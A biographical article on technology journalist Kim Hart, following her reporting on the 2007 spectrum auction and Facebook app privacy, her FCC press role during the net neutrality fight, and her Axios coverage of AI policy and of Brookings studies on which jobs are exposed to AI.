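# Kim Hart: technology reporter and Axios technology editor

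## From The Washington Post to the FCC, 2004–2016

Kim Hart is an American journalist who covered technology and telecommunications policy in Washington and became the first technology editor of the news site Axios in December 2016. She first reported on phone companies, airwaves auctions and local web start-ups, and by the late 2010s she also covered automation and artificial intelligence (AI). Before Axios, she worked for three news organisations in and around Washington, a telecoms company, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the networks she had written about.

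Hart took a bachelor's degree in journalism and public relations at the University of Florida and a master's in journalism at the University of Maryland. IAPP's *Kim Hart*, a speaker's biography for a 2019 privacy conference, gives both degrees and then has her career begin at The Washington Post, which skips some smaller jobs. Clark (2010), in *The Hill's Kim Hart to Co-Moderate … Town Hall*, adds The Baltimore Sun, several Florida newspapers and American Journalism Review, a magazine about the press. The months come from LittleSis' *Kim Hart*, a copy of a LinkedIn profile, so they are Hart's own account at second hand: editorial assistant at the Review from August 2004, contributing writer for the Sun during 2005, then assistant editor at The News-Press in Fort Myers until June 2006. (Several biographies still online call Hart managing editor of Axios, a post she no longer holds.)

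### The Washington Post, 2006–2009

The Post hired Hart as a business reporter in June 2006. She covered national technology and telecommunications, as well as Washington-area start-ups and venture capital, and wrote a weekly technology column, "The Download".

On 30 July 2007, The Washington Post ran Hart's *FCC to Rule on Wireless Auction* (2007) on its front page. The next day, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone, broadcast and internet networks, was due to set the rules for selling some $15 billion of airwaves. Television stations were giving these up as they moved to digital broadcasting. The outcome had been uncertain for months, even though the FCC chairman, whom the president picks, can usually count on a majority because up to three of the five commissioners may belong to one party. Hart's story described how Google had come to influence the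 decision.

The dispute was about who decides what a mobile phone can do. In 2007, carriers such as AT&T and Verizon Wireless chose which handsets worked on their networks and, to a large extent, which websites, music services and search engines a customer could reach. An iPhone worked only on AT&T. Google wanted the FCC to require the winning bidder to open its network to any handset or service, and offered to bid at least $4.6 billion if the commission agreed.

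Hart told this as a lobbying story, month by month. In February Google hired Richard Whitt, a former lawyer for the phone company MCI, to run its telecoms policy. In late April the FCC chairman, Kevin Martin, endorsed the general idea of an open network, and a week later he toured Google's headquarters and invited its leaders to suggest auction rules. Three Google wireless engineers then visited the commissioners. Martin backed a compromise that would open part of the airwaves to all devices but would not meet Google's other demands. AT&T told Google in a filing to "put up or shut up". Google committed its $4.6 billion, and AT&T switched to supporting Martin's plan.

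Much of the reporting relies on documents. Hart best conveys the size of the contest with lobbying figures from public disclosures, which show that Google spent about $770,000 on lobbying Congress in 2006, against $21 million for AT&T and $14.4 million for Verizon. She also draws on the companies' FCC filings and quotes Whitt, a policy analyst, a telecoms lawyer and an unnamed FCC staff member who found Google's people too "used to getting what they want". The sourcing is uneven, though. Hart quotes Whitt twice, takes AT&T's case from a filing, and quotes nobody speaking for Verizon. She does not say whether the carriers declined to talk.

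The commission voted the next day much as she had led readers to expect. In *FCC Meets Google Only Halfway*, Pinchefsky (2007) judged that Google had won half of what it asked for and doubted that it would now bid. If no one offered $4.6 billion for the block of spectrum covered by the open-network condition, the FCC would auction it again without the condition. Lev-Ram (2008) reported in *Google gets its way with new wireless network* that bidding reached that sum in January 2008, so the condition would apply to whoever won. Verizon Wireless later won most of the block.

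Hart covered Google's efforts to sell to the government as well as its lobbying. HPCwire's *Google Goes to Washington, Gearing Up to Put Its Stamp on Government* (2008) reproduces the opening of her Post story on the company's federal sales office in Reston, Virginia. She described an unmarked new building with bean bag chairs and a massage chair on trial, where 18 sales staff were still unpacking. Their job was to persuade agencies to use Google's search, email and mapping tools. ArnoldIT's *Google* (2008), a blog post on the same story, credits Hart and cites her figure that the District of Columbia already had more than 30,000 people using Google's services. The blogger thought she had done a good job of reporting the sales push, which was by then about a year old.

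Her other front-page story from these years, *A Flashy Facebook Page, at a Cost to Privacy* (12 June 2008), was about the quizzes and games that outside developers had been allowed to build for Facebook for a year. There were about 24,000 of them, and by the company's count more than 95 percent of its users had installed at least one. Installing one let its developer see everything in the user's profile except contact details, as well as the profiles of the user's friends, even friends who had never installed one themselves. Members could limit this in their privacy settings, and Facebook told developers to keep the data for no more than 24 hours.

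Hart contrasted that rule with research at the University of Virginia by Adrienne Felt, who had studied 150 of the most popular applications and found that about 90 percent had access to private data they did not need. Facebook's platform director, Ben Ling, promised "swift enforcement" against developers who broke the rules. Felt replied that Facebook could do nothing about the information once it was on another company's server. Felt's argument is stronger, since a time limit on storage means little if Facebook cannot inspect the servers.

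Hart's beat covering local start-ups helped her here. She went to the people who held the data, including Hungry Machine, a company in Washington's Georgetown district with 25 Facebook applications. One of its founders told her that making use of the data "would make a lot of sense", though there were no plans to do so. The co-founder of another application, Loladex, had not ruled out using the data for targeted advertising. Neither had done anything wrong, but both answers show an ordinary commercial temptation to use the data.

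Other outlets had reported Felt's study before Hart did. UVA SRG's *Archive for the 'Social Networks' Category* (2008), her research group's log of its press coverage, lists the Harvard student newspaper in February and the Associated Press in April. Hart's story came two months later and added Facebook's defence and the developers' admissions. Papers including the Los Angeles Times and the Kansas City Star also ran it. The story left out a remedy that Felt and a co-author, David Evans, had proposed, in which a developer would send Facebook an instruction such as "print the birthday here" and Facebook would fill in the date without revealing it to the application. Nearly all of the 150 applications could have worked that way.

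Facebook at first loosened its rules. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, scrapped the 24-hour limit, to cheers from an audience of developers. Four years later the company reversed course and announced sharp restrictions on friends' data, which took effect in April 2015 (Reason, 2018). Reason published its account during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of people through a Facebook application. The magazine found no sign that press coverage had forced the reversal, and apparently found no articles in the Post or The New York Times about the relevant Facebook system in the year before. Hart described the problem early, but there is no good reason to credit her story with the restrictions.

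### The Hill and Politico, 2009–2012

In July 2009 Hart moved to The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, to report on where technology and politics meet. Adweek's *The Hill Scores Hart from WaPo* reports the staff memo announcing her hire. She founded and wrote the paper's technology blog, "Hillicon Valley", named after Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley. Her beat ranged from new gadgets to telecoms regulation. In January 2010 she covered the Consumer Electronics Show for The Hill and, in the same week, co-moderated a debate on internet policy.

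The blog continued after Hart left the paper. One edition, Nagesh's *OVERNIGHT TECH* (2011), was posted at 7:30 p.m. in June 2011 and opened with a letter about the FCC's budget that ten Democratic senators had sent that day. A general newspaper might well have skipped the letter, but it was useful news for lobbyists and congressional aides, the kind of readers Hart's next employer was about to build a business on.

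Politico announced on 21 April 2010 that it had hired Hart. Jim VandeHei, one of the site's founders, wrote the staff memo, *breaking news…* (2010). He planned to extend a formula of "smart morning products, newsy blogs and analysis" to several areas of policy. Hart started in May and became the first author of Morning Tech, the daily newsletter on technology policy.

A daily policy newsletter is an email for people whose work depends on what Congress and the agencies do. It typically covers upcoming hearings and votes, who has filed or leaked what since the previous day, and what rival publications have found out. Morning Tech reaches subscribers at 6 a.m. on weekdays, according to UNC Tech Policy, which interviewed a later author about choosing each day's items. Readers can catch up before their first meeting, and writers can cover a small development in two sentences instead of padding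 it into an article.

Politico had developed the format with Playbook, Mike Allen's morning email. Owens writes in *How Politico kicked off the editorial newsletter renaissance* that earlier newsletters from media companies were little more than lists of links to articles elsewhere, whereas Playbook had a recognisable writer's voice and people read it from start to finish in their inboxes. The format is limiting for a reporter with Hart's interests, because an investigation like the Facebook story, with nine or ten people to interview and a technical study to explain, does not fit easily into a few lines of a morning email.

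Politico (2010) announced on 15 November that it would charge for this kind of reporting through a subscription service, Politico Pro. The service would open in February 2011 with more than 40 journalists covering energy, technology and health care, while the main site stayed free. Hart was to lead the technology team, with half a dozen other reporters under her, including Tony Romm, whom the company by then listed as co-author of Morning Tech. The announcement is promotional, and its claims about "human intelligence" deserve some skepticism, but it does show when Hart went from covering a beat to running one. She stayed at Politico until June 2012.

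### Neustar and the FCC, 2012–2016

Hart then left journalism for four years. In August 2012 she became director of corporate communications at Neustar, a Virginia company that ran the database that let Americans keep their phone numbers when they changed carriers. Eggerton's *FCC Press Secretary Kim Hart Exiting* describes the job as head of media relations. In May 2014 she became press secretary to Tom Wheeler, the Democrat who chaired the FCC, presenting his positions to reporters on the beat she had once covered. Because a press secretary speaks for the office, Wheeler's decisions in those years are not evidence of her own views on regulation.

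The largest of them concerned net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike and may not sell faster delivery to some sites. Hart had mentioned it in her 2007 auction story, in a clumsy half-sentence that applied the name to the practice the rule forbids. The issue had divided Congress by then. In *The Net Neutrality Debate in the United States* (2011), Jeffrey Hart, a scholar with the same surname, traces the dispute to a telecommunications bill that stalled in 2006 because it lacked neutrality guarantees, which Democrats wanted and Republicans opposed.

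The FCC tried to act without a new law but repeatedly reached the limits of its authority. In August 2008 it ordered the cable company Comcast to stop cutting off large file transfers by customers who used certain file-sharing software. Comcast answered that it had only delayed the traffic and that the FCC's neutrality "principles" were an unenforceable policy statement, according to PBS NewsHour's *FCC Rules Comcast Violated Internet Access Policy* (2008). A federal appeals court sided with Comcast in April 2010. The FCC wrote formal rules that December, but Verizon sued, and the same court threw out most of them in January 2014.

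The 2014 ruling depended on how the FCC had classified broadband. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a telephone company is a "common carrier", which must serve all customers on fair terms. The FCC had put broadband in a different category with lighter duties, so the court held that it could not impose common-carrier obligations on broadband companies. Wheeler could either write weaker rules that fit that category or move broadband into the common-carrier category.

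He began with the first, and in May 2014, the month Hart arrived, he proposed rules that would have left room for some paid fast lanes. Close to four million public comments followed, and in November President Obama called for the stricter approach. On 26 February 2015 the commission voted three to two, along party lines, to reclassify broadband as a common-carrier service. Its order barred providers from blocking or slowing lawful content and from taking payment to favour some traffic. The order covered both mobile and fixed networks, but exempted providers from some older telephone rules, including direct control of their prices. AT&T, which would hire Hart in 2021, was among those that challenged the order in court. The FCC won this time, in June 2016, but a Republican majority on the commission repealed the rules at the end of 2017.

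Hart had left the FCC by then. Her last day was 2 December 2016, seven weeks before the change of president. The following Monday she went back to working for VandeHei, as technology editor of a news venture whose name was not yet public.

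## Running technology coverage at Axios, 2016–2019

Axios's founders, VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz, all came from Politico and took the name from the Greek for "worthy". Poynter (2016) inferred from job advertisements and VandeHei's remarks that Axios would cover the overlap between business, technology and politics, because plenty of outlets already covered each separately. One advertisement sought a Silicon Valley reporter for "the collision of government policy and the world's most important technology companies". Hart had covered the same subject from Washington until she left journalism in 2012.

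Hart started on 5 December 2016 to oversee all technology coverage. According to a Recode report quoted by Talking Biz News, she would work "in parallel" with Dan Primack, a finance reporter from Fortune. David McCabe, who had covered technology for The Hill, would report to her, and she expected to hire two more reporters before Axios launched. Investors, including NBCUniversal, had put in a reported $10 million. NBCUniversal belongs to Comcast, a cable company that Hart's team was bound to write about.

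The first newsletters went out on 9 January 2017, and Nieman Lab's *Axios launches newsletters, gearing up toward a full-fledged site just in time* (2017) gave 18 January as the launch date for the full site, two days before Donald Trump's inauguration. About 50 people worked at Axios by then. CJR's *Axios aims to speak the language of the swamp* (2017) found the stories fairly conventional, except that they rarely exceeded a few hundred words and used one-sentence labels such as "Why this matters". VandeHei called the style "smart brevity". The company planned to earn money first from events and advertisements written to resemble its articles, and later from expensive subscriptions for industry and political insiders. CJR doubted the journalism more than the business plan, because Axios depended on access to officials and the new administration's aides kept contradicting one another.

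The main outlet for Hart's team was Login, Ina Fried's daily technology newsletter. In the 15 March 2017 issue (Axios, 2017), Fried thanked Hart and McCabe in Washington and Kia Kokalitcheva in San Francisco for their help, and said Hart was in Austin to speak on a panel about internet policy over the next four years. Login typically summarized a colleague's article in a few bullets and credited it in passing, and these credits still identify some of Hart's own reporting from that year.

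Hart became managing editor at Axios in December 2017, after a year as technology editor, according to the copy of her LinkedIn profile at LittleSis. There is little public record of her work in that role, and much more of her appearances on air and on stage.

### Net neutrality and Cloudflare

Hart's last weeks as technology editor coincided with the repeal of the net neutrality rules that the FCC had adopted while she was its chairman's press secretary. Ajit Pai, the chairman under Trump, proposed the repeal on 21 November 2017, and Hart explained it the same day in PBS News Hour's *How will rolling back net neutrality affect consumers*. The interviewer, Jeffrey Brown, disclosed that "she worked in the FCC during the prior administration" but did not specify the job. Hart named Tom Wheeler as the chairman behind the 2015 rules without mentioning that she had been his press secretary. She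 did not hide the job elsewhere, and the biography that IAPP published when she was managing editor mentions it in the second sentence. No critic is on record as objecting to her covering the subject.

Hart gave viewers an even-handed account. She explained what the 2015 rules forbade and Pai's case that "burdensome" regulation would discourage companies from extending their networks to hard-to-reach places. She also made a point that did not help her old employer's side. Ten years earlier, she said, Google, Facebook and Netflix had been "little guys" who needed protection from the phone and cable companies, but they were now large media businesses with bargaining power of their own, and losing the rules threatened their profits much less. "Little guys" understated Google's strength, since the company had offered billions of dollars for airwaves in 2007, as Hart herself reported. But her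 account of how the two sides' interests had shifted was sound, and it helps explain why the fight by then looked less like a contest between two groups of giants.

Hart thought the effect on customers would depend on the small print. Pai's plan would let a provider slow or block a website as long as it disclosed the practice, so customers would have to check what their own contracts allowed. She expected the commission to approve the repeal and said opponents would "almost certainly" sue.

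The commission approved it on 14 December, along party lines. Axios' *FCC votes to remove net neutrality rules* (2017) may not be Hart's work, as its author is uncertain. The article listed the prohibitions that had been removed and named Comcast first among the companies that stood to gain. It did not mention that the FCC had also barred the states from writing their own rules, which Arbel and Ortutay (2017) reported for the Associated Press in *FCC repeals net neutrality rules designed to provide equal access to internet*. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but threw out the bar on state laws. The FCC restored national rules in 2024, but another court struck those down in January 2025, leaving state laws as the main protection. In NPR's *What may be next after a federal court struck down the FCC's* (2025), the law professor Barbara van Schewick called the 2025 ruling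 a huge setback for people and businesses that rely on the internet.

Five days after the vote, in the Login of 19 December, Axios (2017) published the answers McCabe had gathered on what eight internet providers would promise. Comcast had "no plans" to sell fast lanes but did not rule them out. AT&T said it lacked the technical means to favour a website's traffic on request. T-Mobile declined to comment. The wording was important because regulators can act against a company that breaks a public promise, but a statement about present plans is not a promise. In the same issue, Hart reported that Microsoft was backing a Senate bill to let employees take sexual harassment claims to court. Many employment contracts forced such claims into private arbitration, and Microsoft was dropping those clauses from its own contracts.

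Axios' *Why Cloudflare's CEO took down The Daily Stormer* (2017) is the best surviving example of Hart as an interviewer because it prints her questions. Axios ran it two days before the FCC vote, and that day's Login (Axios, 2017) credits it to her. Cloudflare's network carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, but few people had heard of the company until it showed that it could take a site offline. In August 2017, after the white supremacist march in Charlottesville, Virginia, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, stopped serving The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, which then went down.

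Hart first asked Prince why he opposed repealing the FCC's rules when he had opposed the rules themselves in 2015. Prince answered that withdrawing regulation is different from never having had it, and that more internet providers now owned content they would want to favour. He thought the people most at risk were founders of companies that did not exist yet, who had nobody to lobby for them. Hart then raised Pai's argument that Google and Facebook threatened the open internet more than the phone and cable companies did. Prince partly agreed, since any gatekeeper can abuse its position, but he did not see that as a reason to create more gatekeepers.

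Prince then said Cloudflare's role was to move bytes, "not to pick winners", and Hart asked how that was consistent with its handling of the Daily Stormer. Prince said he would do the same again, because "we needed to provoke the conversation" about what companies like his should be allowed to decide. He doubted that one rule could fit Facebook, Cloudflare and AT&T.

That answer is weaker than it sounds, because wanting to start a debate is a strange reason to remove one particular site and gives no test for the next case. Hart did not pursue this in the excerpts, which Axios edited for length. Cloudflare went on to drop the message board 8chan in 2019 and the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. The interview still describes the problem well. Hart asked about the FCC and the Daily Stormer together, which got Prince to treat both as a question of who may decide what reaches a reader.

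### How AI entered the coverage

AI entered Axios's technology coverage in 2017 mostly as a subject for legislation and a threat to jobs. People other than Hart did most of the reporting that can be traced to an author.

The earliest strand was Steve LeVine's weekly newsletter, Future of Work, which Axios (2017) launched on 4 June. LeVine organised it around the question "Is this time different?" In earlier upheavals, people had found new work to replace what machines took over, and he wanted to know whether robots and AI would break that pattern. The first issue cited a commission on the future of work, where 58 percent of members thought the pattern would break. It contrasted their view with that of the investor Marc Andreessen, who believed America's problem was a shortage of workers.

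LeVine's own point was that even if new jobs eventually arrived, a generation or two could suffer first. He estimated that about six decades passed between the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines, and the stabilisation of working-class incomes later in the nineteenth century. This is a better argument than the headline question because it doesn't depend on how that question is answered.

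Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, was circulating a draft bill to set up an advisory committee on AI. Axios obtained the text and reported on it in *Senator wants administration to reckon with A.I*, which cannot be credited to Hart or any other named reporter. The committee would advise the Secretary of Commerce and include companies, civil liberties groups and organised labour. It would consider questions such as how to remove bias from algorithms and whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created by 2025, but would have no power to order anything. The article argued that the bill could still matter because federal law did not yet define AI, although Nevada had defined it in its rules for driverless cars.

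Cantwell found Republican support, and in December 2017 the draft became the FUTURE of AI Act. John Delaney and Pete Olson, co-chairs of the AI Caucus, introduced the House version. Bloomberg Law's *What Congress's First Steps Into AI Legislation Portend* grouped it with a few other early bills, including the AI JOBS Act, which called for a Department of Labor report on AI and the workforce. Neither became law. But Congress defined AI in a 2018 defence act, and a later defence act, which took effect in January 2021, created a national AI advisory committee much like the one Cantwell had wanted.

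The bill that got furthest at the time covered self-driving cars. On 6 September 2017, Axios (2017) led Login with McCabe's report that the House was about to pass the first major legislation on self-driving vehicles, "an early step to outline standards for artificial intelligence-driven technologies". The bill would let federal rules override some state laws, so that manufacturers would not face different standards in each state. It would exempt more test vehicles from existing safety standards, and would require manufacturers to protect the cars against hackers and their passengers' data against misuse. It did not cover trucks, and states would keep control of registration and insurance. McCabe also pointed out that the agency responsible for writing the detailed safety standards had no head. The House passed the bill, but the Senate never voted on its own version, and both bills expired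 at the end of that Congress.

McCabe reported to Hart, so the story came from her desk, though nothing shows how involved Hart was. LeVine's newsletter has no known connection to her desk.

Fried was on holiday for the Login of 14 August 2017, and the guest host did not sign the issue (Axios, 2017). It has two items on AI. In one, Bret Taylor, head of the software company Quip, tells Kokalitcheva in an interview that firms introducing automation have "sort of a moral obligation" to help workers retrain. The other quotes Elon Musk's view that governments should regulate AI as they do cars, planes and drugs. The host names Kokalitcheva and several other colleagues but never Hart or McCabe, so the host may well have been one of those two. This inference is too weak to credit Hart with choosing the items.

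The host of Login on 11 December was again unnamed, but was certainly not Hart, whom the host described as out of town (Axios, 2017). The host and LeVine warned that automation had removed layers of workers at the bottom of companies and was now threatening middle managers. They added that Washington was still "asking lots of questions". The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI the next day.

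### The AI Caucus interviews, December 2018

Congress asked many more questions about AI over the following year. R Street's *Washington's growing AI anxiety* found that the 2017–2018 Congress had already mentioned AI more often in bills and in its official record than any previous Congress. A House subcommittee began a series of hearings in February 2018, and that September its leaders, Hurd and Kelly (2018), concluded in *Rise of the Machines* that AI was still an immature technology.

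The AI Caucus was part of the same effort. Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Olson, a Texas Republican, launched it in May 2017 to inform other House members about AI. Such a caucus is a voluntary group with no power to write or block bills, so its influence depends on what its members learn and whom they can persuade. On 13 December 2018 Hart interviewed both men and another member, Michigan Democrat Debbie Dingell, on stage in Washington. Axios (2018) streamed the event live, and LeVine, by then the site's Future editor, joined Hart at the end.

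Axios' summary, *The Reality of the Artificial*, includes the politicians' answers but hardly any of Hart's questions, so readers cannot tell whether she challenged them. The contrast with the Cloudflare interview is unfortunate because the summary is the fullest record of her work on AI from these years.

Asked what had inspired the caucus, Olson called AI the future of the entire world and named cancer, cyber-attacks and drunk driving as problems it might solve. He gave the caucus's motto as "Educate before we legislate". This was defensible in 2018, because few members of Congress knew much about the technology and a bad early definition could have lasted for decades. But the motto did not specify when the education would be complete or who would do the teaching. More than four years later, Axios' *Who's schooling Congress on AI* (2023) reported that the caucus was still active and that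 companies were "scrambling to inform" lawmakers' opinions. At one retreat for Democrats that month, the panel on AI policy featured SAP, IBM, two technology trade groups and a nonprofit.

The three politicians differed more on jobs than Axios suggested when it described them all as urging Americans to embrace AI. Dingell was the most confident. Michigan had a great deal to lose if machines displaced factory workers, but she expected Detroit to lead in self-driving cars. She said of AI, "It's going to create jobs", though she acknowledged that there were many issues to discuss. Delaney was more worried. He said a country that does not prepare for change ends up with "a great sorting machine of winners and people who get left behind". He thought this had already happened in recent decades, when there was plenty of innovation but government failed to spread the gains.

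Dingell and Delaney both wanted safety rules, but neither gave much detail. Dingell thought the difficulty was regulating something that changed so quickly, and held that consumers must be safe throughout. Delaney thought safeguards and "extraordinary innovation" could go together, starting with giving individuals "some control over their data" so that they would have a sense of what others were using it for. But knowing how a company uses your data does not give you the control to stop it, as Hart's 2008 story on Facebook applications had shown.

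LeVine then disagreed with the mood of the morning. He said the early story about AI and work was "apocalypse soon", but for the past year the public had heard that people would keep their jobs and even get better ones, "and that's not true". Technology always "goes slow and then really fast", he said, and 2018 was still in the slow part, with the damage showing up as flat wages. Over the next decade, he predicted, "we're going to see a tornado rip through the workplace". He hoped that, with great vigilance, the country might retrain people for other kinds of work.

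LeVine was right to resist the reassurance, which nobody at the event had backed with evidence. But he overstated his case when he claimed that "no one disputes" the coming tornado. Andreessen had disputed it in the first issue of LeVine's newsletter, and so, presumably, did some of the 42 percent of commissioners who had not agreed that this time was different. Flat wages were poor evidence too, since economists also attributed them to trade, weaker unions and slow productivity growth.

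Intel, which makes chips that run AI software, sponsored the event, and Axios thanked it at the foot of the summary. Such sponsorships were part of Axios's business plan from the start. There is no evidence that Intel chose the guests or the questions, and the sharpest dissent that morning came from Axios's own editor, LeVine. But before he spoke, three members of Congress had recommended Intel's line of business to the audience.

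Delaney, who was giving up his post in the caucus to run for president, predicted that morning that AI would be one of the "three or four issues" that mattered most in the 2020 election. The pandemic, the economy, health care and race dominated the campaign instead, and Delaney had dropped out by the end of January 2020, before anyone voted. Another Democrat, Andrew Yang, came closest to proving him right by building a campaign on the jobs that automation would destroy and proposing to pay every adult $1,000 a month. Yang drew a devoted following but few votes, and withdrew in February. Delaney seems to have been wrong about the timing. Axios' *Mackenzie Weinger*, a list of one reporter's stories, includes several on AI from March 2026 alone, one of them about a plan by President Trump that urged Congress to overrule the states.

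LeVine's forecast covers the decade to the end of 2028, so it is still open. It is also hard to judge, because he never said how many lost jobs would count as a tornado, or how to distinguish them from jobs lost to a pandemic or a recession. "Slow and then really fast" has proved a good description of AI itself since 2018. It is harder to tell whether it describes the workplace, and the same list includes a story from 6 March 2026 about senators of both parties who wanted better data on the jobs AI was disrupting.

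## The Axios Cities newsletter and the move to AT&amp;T, 2019–2021

In the summer of 2019, Hart returned from editing to writing. Axios named her its cities correspondent and gave her a weekly newsletter, Axios Cities, which went out on Wednesday afternoons starting 10 July. According to MediaPost's *Latest 'Axios' Newsletter Focuses On Innovations, Changing City Trends*, Scott Rosenberg took over her editing job, and AT&T was the newsletter's launch sponsor.

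Axios advertised the newsletter as a guide to "the technology & market forces shaping our cities", and it covered market forces at least as much as technology. Hart's first lead story, which Axios (2019) also put at the top of that morning's general newsletter, was about the concentration of wealth. In 2017, 25 of the 384 metropolitan areas in the United States accounted for more than half of the country's $19.5 trillion output.

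Issues were 1,400 to 1,900 words long and divided into six to eight numbered items. They opened with a lead story, followed by shorter pieces by Hart or her colleagues and links to other outlets' reporting on cities, and ended with something light, such as a website for renting strangers' swimming pools. Colleagues' items carried their names, but many other items were unsigned. Hart's role as the newsletter's writer is not enough to credit her with all the unsigned items.

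Members of Congress had discussed AI in hearings and advisory committees, as they were doing when Hart interviewed three House members in December 2018, but city officials were more likely to encounter it as something a company wanted to sell them or put on their streets. In the 4 September 2019 issue (Axios, 2019), Marisa Fernandez reported that Starship Technologies planned to send delivery robots to 100 college campuses by 2022, and noted that many students in those towns rely on food-service jobs. Hart and Joann Muller wrote about using self-driving cars to evacuate people before hurricanes. They relied largely on one former Florida emergency chief, who also warned that if people gave up owning cars, there might be too few vehicles when everyone had to leave at once.

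In the same issue, an outside contributor, Miriam Vogel, warned about a proposed federal housing rule. The rule would protect lenders from liability for decisions they made with an algorithm, provided a recognised company had supplied the algorithm. She worried that software can use facts that correlate with race or sex, such as whether someone has a bank account, and so hide illegal discrimination from the people it harms.

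### White-collar work and the two Brookings studies

The newsletter's most direct treatment of AI and jobs, "AI is coming for white-collar workers in big cities", ran without a byline on 20 November 2019 (Axios, 2019). That morning's general Axios newsletter credits it to Erica Pandey and Hart, in that order (Axios, 2019).

Pandey and Hart wrote that robots were upending factory work and trucking in the middle of the country, while AI was about to reach white-collar jobs in "superstar coastal cities". They based this on a study that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, released the same day.

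Ten months earlier, the same three researchers had reached very different conclusions in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019). They combined data on where people in each occupation worked with McKinsey Global Institute estimates of how much of that work existing technology could do. In about a quarter of US jobs, machines could do more than 70 percent of the tasks. Most of these jobs were in fields such as food preparation, production, transport and office administration, and the lowest-paid work was the most exposed. The regional difference was smaller than talk of a threatened heartland suggests, with 47 percent of current tasks automatable in the 19 heartland states and 45 percent elsewhere.

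The November study, *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), used scores by Michael Webb, a Stanford doctoral student who had compared the wording of patents with that of job descriptions. Webb collected 16,400 patents with terms such as "neural network" in their titles or abstracts. He used an algorithm to extract about 8,000 pairs of a verb and its object, such as "diagnose disease" from "Method for diagnosing diseases", and counted how often the pairs appeared in patent titles.

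He did the same with O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation. The doctor's task "Interpret tests to diagnose patients' condition" gives the pairs "interpret, test" and "diagnose, condition". The more an occupation's pairs overlapped with those in the patents, the higher its score, and tasks that were frequent or important in the job counted for more. Webb then rescaled the scores so that the average was zero and a score of 1 meant one standard deviation above it. The Brookings researchers combined these scores with employment figures to rank industries, groups of workers and places.

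Market research analysts scored 3.03, sales managers 2.77, computer programmers 1.96 and personal financial advisers 1.33. Restaurant cooks were at the low end, with −1.37. Of the 769 occupations, 740 had some overlap with the patents.

| | January 2019: all automation (share of tasks) | November 2019: AI only (standardised score) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs rated highly exposed | 36 million, 25% | 25 million, 18% |
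| Education | 24% for jobs that require a bachelor's degree, 55% for the rest | 0.21 for workers with a bachelor's degree, 0.04 for those with only high school |
| Most exposed state | Indiana, 48.7% | Indiana, 0.07 |
| San Jose | 40%, second lowest of the 100 largest metro areas | 0.20, highest of the 100 |
| New York metro area | below 43%, among the lowest | −0.05, 81st of the 100 |

The two studies differ mainly because they measured different technologies. Robots and ordinary software dominated the January estimates, and both are best at routine work that follows fixed rules. AI patents are about recognising patterns and making predictions, and Brookings' *Automation and artificial intelligence sound similar but may have vastly different impacts* observes that many jobs in business, health and management consist largely of prediction under uncertainty. An unsigned item in the previous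 week's issue of Hart's newsletter (Axios, 2019) had said low-wage workers were more likely to suffer from automation. That was compatible with the new story only if automation and AI were kept separate, so Pandey and Hart did well to explain that most earlier research had lumped them together.

The shares of jobs highly exposed to robots and to AI, 25 and 18 percent, are not directly comparable. Muro and his co-authors found the percentile of occupations at which the 70 percent cutoff fell in McKinsey's data, then set the cutoff for a high AI score at the same percentile. This largely fixed in advance how many occupations would count as highly exposed. The share of jobs is lower for AI mostly because the occupations at the top of the AI list employ fewer people, so it is not evidence that AI will affect a smaller share of jobs than robots, although the researchers did describe the coming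 disruption as "relatively confined". They admitted in a note that such cutoffs are "quite arbitrary".

The Axios headline also doesn't match the study's geography well. Of the ten places that Pandey and Hart listed as highly exposed, only San Jose and Seattle could be called coastal superstars. The others included Detroit, Louisville and the farming centre of Madera, California. Boston scored 0.01, Los Angeles −0.03 and New York −0.05, all close to or below the average. The most exposed metro area of any size was Elkhart-Goshen, a manufacturing centre in Indiana, which scored 0.43. Farming, fishing and forestry workers scored higher as a group than computer and mathematical workers.

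In the item, Pandey and Hart suggested that states such as Michigan and Indiana might be hit twice, with robots displacing blue-collar workers and AI affecting white-collar ones. That inference is weakened because the study attributed the heartland's exposure to AI mainly to manufacturing, so many of the same factory workers were probably counted as exposed to both.

Pandey and Hart's largest omission was the difference between exposure to AI and job loss. Muro and colleagues stressed that a high score meant some impact, "whether positive or negative", and did not show that any employer had adopted AI. Pandey and Hart wrote of jobs that AI would "affect", but they also said that radiologists, lawyers and marketers could find their roles "drastically diminished". The study gives little support for the claim about radiologists. It cites research in which image recognition touched only two of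 the 29 tasks that O*NET lists for them, and raises the possibility that their numbers would grow. Legal occupations as a group scored 0.14, barely above average.

Some of the alarm came from the editing. In the morning newsletter, AI was "poised to take over" white-collar jobs. In Axios Cities it was "poised to hit" them, and in the website version, *AI is coming for white-collar workers*, it was "poised to deeply alter" them. The website's wording is closest to the research. That version also kept Muro's point that well-paid workers, with more education and savings, would cope better than factory workers had. All three versions left out Webb and the 18 percent figure. The Brookings researchers were not wholly neutral either. They were certain AI would replace some well-paid prediction work, and noted that Webb thought job losses likely because robots and software had caused them before.

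### How the forecasts have fared

No one has yet tested the Brookings scores directly against what happened to the jobs. The closest test is in a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago by Broady, Dunson and Barr. *Rethinking Automation Risk* compares two other sets of scores with employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. One set came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who in 2017 rated 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of computerisation. The other came from a 2025 study of 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which measured how well AI helped with the work of each occupation.

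Employment in the 38 occupations with the highest Copilot scores rose by 4 percent, to 8.6 million, and wages rose by 22 percent. In the 35 occupations with the lowest scores, mostly manual jobs, employment ended about 1 percent below its 2019 level. So AI had not caused a general collapse in the work it was best at. But employment in the high-scoring group grew slightly less than total US employment, which rose by roughly 5 percent over the same years, and the group shrank slightly in 2024.

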